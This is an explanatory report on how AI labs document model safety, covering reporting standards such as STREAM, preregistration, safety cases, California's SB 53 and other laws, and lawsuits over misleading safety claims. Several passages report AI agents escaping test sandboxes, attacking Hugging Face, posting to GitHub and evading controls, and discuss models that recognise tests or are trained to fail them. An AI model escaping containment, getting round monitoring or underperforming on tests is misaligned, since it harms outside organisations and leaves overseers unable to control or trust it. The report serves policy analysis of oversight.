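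### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a lab writes, "Extensive testing found that our model does not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons." In the form STREAM requires, with invented figures, the claim might become:

> We are concerned about people with no more than an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known pathogen. To find out whether the model can solve their laboratory problems, we gave it 120 open-ended questions, one of which we print below with the pathogen's name removed. We tested the launch version with its safeguards off and web search on. Over ten runs it averaged 48% (95% confidence interval 44–52%), and its best run reached 57%. Fourteen virologists, who had eight hours and the internet but no AI, averaged 55%. Before testing, we told a government institute that we would rule this ability out if the average was below 40% and assume it if the average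 was above 55%. The result falls between the two, so we are launching the model with our stronger biological safeguards.

Once the report includes the score and both thresholds, the lab can no longer write that the model "does not meaningfully help novices", because its own test was inconclusive. A complete version would also explain who wrote and graded the questions, how the lab prompted the model, and whether anyone on the safety team disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they supply a three-page template.

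### Choosing the threshold before the result

The invented lab also committed to an interpretation of the score before knowing it. Researchers call this preregistration, and few labs do it publicly.

A little arithmetic shows why the order matters. Suppose there are five defensible ways to score a test, and each has a 30% chance of putting the model below the worrying level. A lab that picks one in advance has a 30% chance of a reassuring result. If it can look at all five results before picking, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is reassuring is

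1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Different ways of scoring the same test usually agree more than this, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 30%. Preregistration can also fill the gap that STREAM leaves, because if a lab has registered ten tests and reports six, anyone with the list can ask about the other four.

McCaslin and colleagues separate scores that rule an ability out from scores that rule it in. In one of their examples, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A model that scores above 60% may or may not have that skill, and the AI lab has to test it further.

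A lab also needs a rule for combining its test results. Stein-Perlman could not find one in the o3 card. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example, in which the lab raises the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, such as the model beating the average expert on two benchmarks or raising novices' success by 30 percentage points.

In the reports that Reed and colleagues studied, Anthropic came closest. It published a threshold for each main test but did not say how it would combine the tests. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues have a reasonable answer to labs that, like Anthropic, say they can't fix the decisive tests in advance. A lab can publish an indicative, nonbinding list of results that would alarm it, and explain why if it later interprets the evidence differently.

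A lab that preregisters its tests can still choose an absurdly high threshold, but if it publishes the threshold before testing, critics can object while the launch is still undecided.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe enough to release, which even a complete set of preregistered results doesn't provide. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives an argument and evidence for each. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. McCaslin and colleagues consider them an excellent way to connect tests with conclusions, but far more detailed than a system card needs to be.

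A very short safety case for the claim "Our model can't enable a novice to make a pathogen on our list" might look like this.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices need help with laboratory problems | This is where inexperienced people usually fail | Interviews with virologists; laboratory trials |
| The model can't give that help | It does badly even on an easier task | A benchmark score below the level that rules the ability out |
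| The test drew out the model's best performance | More effort had stopped raising the score | Records of the prompts, tools and training that the lab tried |
| The result applies to the released model | Later training added nothing relevant | A repeat test on the final version |

The main claim depends on all four of these. If the lab is 90% confident in each, and they are independent, it should be only about 66% confident that all of them hold (0.9⁴). A summary that rates the evidence as "strong" on each point would not show this lower figure. Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4 was weak on the point in the last row, because its planning trial had used an earlier version of the model.

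Labs write safety cases to support a conclusion, usually one they want to reach, and a long argument can be persuasive but wrong. The table format helps skeptical reviewers most, because each row gives them something specific to challenge, and a missing row is easier to spot than an omission in 200 pages of results.

### Standards for reports, tests and companies

Labs often mention the standards they meet, so customers need to know what each standard covers. STREAM covers how a lab reports a test. A testing standard, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's rule on how many days an outside evaluator should have, covers how someone runs the test. A management standard covers the company's procedures and who is responsible for them.

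The best-known management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organizations published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, run internal audits and fix the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that the company does these things. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any Claude model is safe. The standard sets no score that a model has to reach on a biology or hacking test, and it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two labs could therefore follow their procedures equally well and release models that differ greatly in danger. Anthropic received its certificate four months before it launched Claude Opus 4, a model for which it could not rule out serious biological risk. The standard is still useful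 because it requires certified companies to carry out the internal audits that SaferAI found missing from most safety frameworks.

The White House accord is also producing management standards for the six companies' internal controls. Those standards are due on January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

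The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for American work on testing standards. Its draft guide to running automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, was open for comment until March 31, 2026. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the guide's practices are voluntary, so labs can ignore them.

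CAISI has also published AI 800-3, on statistics. According to NIST's *New Report*, common ways of reporting benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misjudge the uncertainty. Anthropic's bioweapons questions can illustrate all three. Sonnet 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions, or 52%. That figure is exact if only those 33 questions matter. If they stand for a much larger pool of possible questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

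1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* the number of questions. Here it comes to 17 percentage points, so the share in the whole pool could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. This is still below Anthropic's line of 80%, but much less precise than "17 of 33" sounds.

CAISI has been an unstable place to do this work. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had already replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic.

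The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. They are concentrating on uses the law treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and in October 2025 they released a draft on quality management for comment. The leading labs' general-purpose models come under a separate Code of Practice, so these standards are unlikely to give readers a common format for system cards.

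### Ticking boxes and training to the test

A lab could treat any of these standards as a form to fill in. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specifics, such as the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers. Almost any sentence would satisfy a vaguer question, such as whether a report describes how the lab developed a test. Five people then tried a near-final version on two reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. Specific questions make it harder to give empty answers, but a lab can still describe a useless test thoroughly, and only an expert reader or an auditor will notice.

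Another weakness of standard tests is that companies can prepare for them. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning. An AI lab could train a model to fail the particular weapons questions in a standard test while leaving it able to answer similar ones. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggests replacing the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually using secret ones that the labs had no part in writing. He was mainly concerned with labs that tune their models to known questions. Secret questions would help with that, but not with weak elicitation or with models that recognize when they are being tested.

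Another worry is that a standard would freeze methods that researchers are still working out. This is a good argument against requiring a particular benchmark, since models have saturated many of them within a year or two, but a weaker one against a reporting standard. Whatever test a lab uses in 2028, readers will want to know which version of the model it tested and how many times it ran the test. STREAM also leaves some room for change. For instance, a lab may omit the experts' score if it explains that models have far surpassed experts on that test. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect to correct it.

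### A standards body run by the labs

Somebody has to maintain such standards, and the labs may do it themselves. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed an American body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The labs would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States.

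By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of this kind. A person familiar with the talks told CNN they would continue with or without the Trump administration (*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, CNN via Scripps News). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

Later that month, the news site The Information reported that the three labs had tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough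 support inside the administration. Nobody has yet explained how the authority would enforce its rules.

Without federal oversight, the authority would lack an important part of the model it is copying. The companies being audited would control the body that certifies their auditors. On paper, this is worse than the system in Gujarat, where a court and a state regulator at least set the terms.

FINRA has many critics, even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it isn't neutral.

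Smaller companies fear that the largest labs will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as writing of AI guardrails, "The dispute is over who writes them." Gomez has his own interest in the rules, since Cohere's safety framework came last in SaferAI's scoring. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has a similar concern. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

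Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. This answers part of the complaint, because a start-up would face no tests until it built a model comparable to the leaders'. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted two further changes: a clear timetable for making the system mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

Gadinis thinks an industry can pay for its standards without controlling them, and uses accounting as his example. In 1973 the profession's own organizations set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. He describes it as a club for its first quarter century. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had the power to veto appointments to the board, but no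 other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

This arrangement would suit AI well because a president who disliked a rule could not simply order the board to change it. But the accountants reformed their group only after the SEC refused to recognize its standards, and no public body currently has similar power over the authority the three labs are planning.

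## Laws that require safety documents and forbid false ones

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes the leading labs write safety documents, without waiting for the labs to agree on standards. These laws also change the legal status of what the labs write. Until 2026, an American lab that ignored its own safety framework risked critical articles and perhaps some lost customers, but in California it now also risks a lawsuit from the state.

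### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

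SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Much of a typical system card therefore falls outside the law. For example, a lab that exaggerated how well its chatbot answers medical questions could be liable only under other laws.

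A large developer has to:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the lab's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than its launch, summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A system card counts;
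- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The launch-day deadline addresses the missing and late cards of 2025. xAI's card for Grok 4.5 was dated six days after the model's launch in July 2026. It would have missed the deadline if the model was big enough for the law to cover and xAI had not published the same information elsewhere. The rule is weaker for updates, because each lab sets out in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google could still argue, as it did over Deep Think, that the old tests were enough.

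None of these duties requires a particular level of safety. A lab can set an absurdly high danger threshold and still comply, as long as it publishes the threshold and sticks to it. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit either. A lab has to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that none did.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", but lawyers usually call a statement material if it would matter to a reasonable consumer's or investor's decision. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a lab could break it by giving a correct figure but leaving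 out something important.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a lab writes that its safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and an attacker later finds a way past them. If the lab had tested the safeguards carefully, the exception would probably protect it. But the managers' sincerity shouldn't be enough if the lab's own testers had already found a reliable way past the safeguards and the managers hadn't bothered to read the report.

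This is a sensible way to treat honest mistakes in a young science, but it makes cases harder to win. The Attorney General would have to show what the lab knew, and most of that evidence is inside the lab. SB 53 helps a little. A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

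Employees are the other source of evidence. If staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a serious danger, the lab may not punish them for it. If such an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

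*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who is protected. According to a California State Assembly analysis, contractors lost their protection. An engineer without safety duties who finds a misleading safety claim isn't a "covered employee" either. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who aren't covered if they report violations of SB 53. They have less protection than covered employees when they report something dangerous but legal.

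A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to the Assembly analysis, the maximum had been $10 million before the late changes, which also added the good-faith exception. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements, but its penalty clause doesn't mention those developers.

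Supporters describe the approach as "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and colleagues explain that California trusts the labs to design their own safety practices, has them disclose the evidence, and expects government bodies to check it. The aim is to collect evidence now to improve later laws. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification, and Singer and colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

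### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and that the amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it and report safety incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law.

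Unlike California, New York will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If labs keep publishing vague thresholds, that office may be able to demand clearer ones without waiting for the legislature.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Most of the leading labs have signed a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still satisfy the act in some other way.

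| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
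| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the Code, a lab gives the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework, and a report on each model before releasing it in Europe. The public gets summaries, and only where they are needed to deal with the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of a longer document written for the Code. In the summary, OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undo that judgment. Stein-Perlman complained that the labs' 2025 reports lacked this kind of reasoning, which European officials can now see but most readers can't.

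The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab has searched and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few evaluators, labs might use the second exemption often.

Giving the fuller report to a regulator is a reasonable answer to labs that cite secrecy, since officials can read a sensitive test result without publishing it. It does less to curb marketing, because customers and journalists still rely on the version the lab wrote for them, unless officials compare that version with the fuller report and object.

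### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the company's framework. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level and couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. In one test, it completed 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

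OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table that lists each danger level with the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. One safeguard listed for a High rating in cybersecurity is protection against misalignment (a model working against its developers) whenever OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. That entry has no further conditions, but the column describing the risk mentions models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

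The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI had already made this point in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions.

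Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. An outsider had tentatively read the clause the same way as the Midas Project before anyone had a stake in the dispute. In April 2025, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the things a High cyber rating would trigger for large-scale internal use, but added "probably".

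Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, its evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Testers at the US government's CAISI saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI also wrote that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's actions only afterward, would not have been an adequate safeguard against these internal risks, so if the clause did apply, OpenAI seems to have conceded that it hadn't done enough.

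A court would still have to decide what the clause meant, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation with no such exception.

No court is known to have done so. The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. That month Bonta was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI, but under other laws.

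The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. He had a point, but the models involved included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the attack doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

### A promise the lab can rewrite

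The disputed clause may not have been legally binding. OpenAI now names its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that satisfies SB 53, but it is unclear whether it had done so by February. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards for its risk tiers but doesn't repeat the disputed clause. OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Fortune's coverage has been inconsistent on this point. In February it said the Midas Project's complaint concerned legally binding commitments, but in July Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

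Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. A lab can therefore promise less in the document the state enforces than in the one it advertises. The ban on misleading statements still covers anything the advertised document says about managing catastrophic risk. But the Attorney General would have to show that the lab had misled people, which is harder than showing that it had broken a rule.

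A framework can also make few commitments that a lab could break. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues this about OpenAI's framework. The law gives labs a reason to write this way, because the state could sue over any specific promise.

A lab can remove a promise it finds inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, the best-known part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said that it worried less careful rivals would set the pace, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

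These are serious reasons, but SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic even if they had been poor, because a lab has to publish a justification within 30 days but doesn't need anyone to approve it. The rule's main benefit is that a lab can't quietly delete a commitment. The lab must also follow the old text until it adopts a new one, so it can't lawfully break a commitment first and revise it afterwards.

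There is a good case for letting labs change their frameworks. Karnofsky's defense of rough early versions depends on labs being able to revise them, and a law that froze the texts would punish the labs that had promised most. Revisions can also make a framework stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. The existing version required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was therefore rewriting the rule at about the time it first had to apply it. That may have been wise,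 but it leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to.

A legislature could reduce the problem without freezing labs' safety frameworks. It could set minimum contents for a framework, or require a notice period before a weakened promise takes effect, so that a lab couldn't relax a rule just in time for a launch.

### Why the July attacks went unreported

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on the harm done. Losing control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights counts if someone dies or is injured. Any other harm has to come from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far more than the harm from a stolen set of test answers.

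The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes such deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. That may be too generous to OpenAI, which had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, not to see whether they would deceive the company and escape. A stronger argument for OpenAI is that exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception.

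OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones. But the public might have learned nothing from a report under SB 53. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them out of public records and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the proposal would require labs to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a lab's internal controls.

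The monitoring proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack and may be too narrow to cover other incidents. Another OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, which might not count as breaching anyone else's security. A duty to monitor also wouldn't require labs to tell the public what they find. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for mandatory disclosure of such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

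That headline slightly simplifies OpenAI's history. The company opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out, OpenAI's 2025 letter asking Newsom to align state rules with federal and international ones didn't mention SB 53 by name.

OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. It said its own new protections had caused "great cost and delays". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said such costs could protect established labs from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt the smallest companies if it also applied to any new duties.

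The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web doubted there was time to act on it. In November, the Carnegie report still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

### A fine too small to matter by itself

SB 53 makes an overstatement only slightly more expensive for a lab. In the earlier example, an overstated claim was worth $200 million to a lab, and the chance of exposure was 5%. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of only $50,000. Even if the state were certain to catch the lab, the fine would equal just 0.5% of the gain. The Attorney General could seek more by counting many violations, but at a 5% chance of exposure, canceling the gain would take 4,000 violations.

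New York cut its planned maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The new $3 million maximum hardly changes a lab's incentive to comply.

European fines can be much larger. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $30 million, well below the $200 million gain, but a one-in-three chance would cancel the gain. The AI Act's fines apply to companies that breach their duties under the act or give the Commission misleading information when it asks for documents, not to every flattering sentence in a system card.

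If a court found that a lab had misled the public about catastrophic risk, the lab could lose customers and investors as well as pay the fine. SB 53 may therefore do more to deter false claims by preserving evidence and protecting employees than by imposing the fine, because both make exposure more likely. But someone who bought a lab's product or shares because of a false safety claim can't sue for the penalty under SB 53, and has to rely on older laws against deception.

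## Lawsuits over misleading safety claims

A lab that exaggerates its product's safety can break laws much older than AI. By early December 2026, California, Florida and eight other states had sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told the public about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had just sold shares, so investors could sue it over what it told them. No court is known to have ruled on whether the accusations are true.

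### What a plaintiff has to show

Suppose a lab writes in a system card, "We test every model in a sealed environment and monitor it at all times," but monitors only one test run in ten. Someone who sues over that sentence has to prove up to four things.

A plaintiff starts by identifying a representation, meaning something the lab conveyed to its audience. An explicit statement is an obvious example, but silence can count too. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception covers omissions and practices as well as false statements. According to the FTC, a company that sells a product also implies that the product is fit for its purpose.

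The representation must also be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was fooled or prove that the lab meant to deceive. In the same 1983 statement, it warned that accurate details in the text may not correct the impression left by a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Simula complained that Anthropic's June card disclosed declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. If a court found such a headline misleading, the correct figures further down might not be a defense.

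A misleading claim must also be material. The FTC (2016) restated the rule that a claim is material if it would probably affect a consumer's decisions about the product. The agency presumes that claims about health and safety are material. A bank choosing a model might well care how closely the lab watches its tests, but a student who wants help with an essay might not.

Private plaintiffs usually have to prove reliance and loss as well. California's Unfair Competition Law, which several of the cases against labs rely on, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *California*, a chapter of a legal reference book, explains that a practice can be fraudulent if it is merely likely to deceive the public. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. According to the legal research site Trellis, the misleading claim need not be the only or even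 the decisive cause of the loss.

Two California Supreme Court decisions make it easier for consumers to sue over misleading claims. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought locks with misleading "Made in U.S.A." labels. The court held that they had lost money if they would not otherwise have bought the locks, even though the locks worked. The court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that only the people who represent a class of consumers must show reliance and loss, not every member. These representatives don't have to identify the exact advertisements they relied on if the company ran a long campaign.

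This helps customers who trusted a lab's general reputation for safety but never opened a system card. People who use a chatbot for free still have a problem, because they may not have lost any money.

Government lawyers don't have to prove that anyone relied on a safety claim or suffered a loss. They also have an advantage when nobody outside the lab can check the claim. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so it can challenge a lab that has no evidence, whereas a private plaintiff in California generally has to prove that the claim is false.

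A lab might object that its system card is a contribution to science and public debate, which American law protects much more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after a critic sued over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike in 2002, holding that a company's factual statements about its own operations can be commercial speech if it makes them to customers to promote sales. A safety report released with a product seems fairly close to that description, but a technical paper about how models deceive their monitors is further from it.

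### Praise, opinion and fact

Many flattering claims never reach trial because courts treat vague praise as puffery, which no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. Lumen Learning, an online textbook, gives "greatest" and "best" as examples.

Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes a software company whose investors accused it of overstating its AI products. A federal court in California dismissed the case, finding that "we feel good about our ability to compete" was too vague to give investors any particular impression. Other statements were forecasts, which the company had issued with warnings that they might turn out wrong.

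Courts would probably treat the labs' safety claims in quite different ways. The first sentence here is invented, and the others come from statements or documents already discussed.

| Claim | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We put safety first" | Puffery | Nobody can measure it |
| Anthropic has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | Probably puffery | "Some of the strongest" is loose, though it does compare Anthropic with its rivals |
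| Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its models | Statement about the future | It misleads if the company had no such intention at the time |
| OpenAI's protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk from Astra | Opinion | It still implies that OpenAI made a serious assessment |
| Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol | Could go either way | It is a broad judgment, but OpenAI tied it to a test |
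| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 | Fact | It is false if staff had found one, and could mislead if they had hardly looked |
| Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | Fact | The logs would settle it |

Putting "we believe" in front of a claim doesn't always protect a lab from liability. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in the documents a company files when it sells shares can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A lab that says "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" could mislead in the same way if nobody had tested them.

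The puffery rule protects the least informative claims. A plaintiff can check a published rate, sample size and threshold, but there is almost nothing to check in a lab's statement that its model is "remarkably safe." Lawsuits alone may therefore push labs toward vaguer documents. A reporting standard such as STREAM has the opposite effect because it requires the specific facts that a court could test.

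### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. It centers on OpenAI's tests of experimental models, including the one that led to the July attack on Hugging Face.

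| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state says was true |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment, and it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face |
| Its isolated test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It continued testing despite evidence that they weren't, and lost control of agents more than 80 times |
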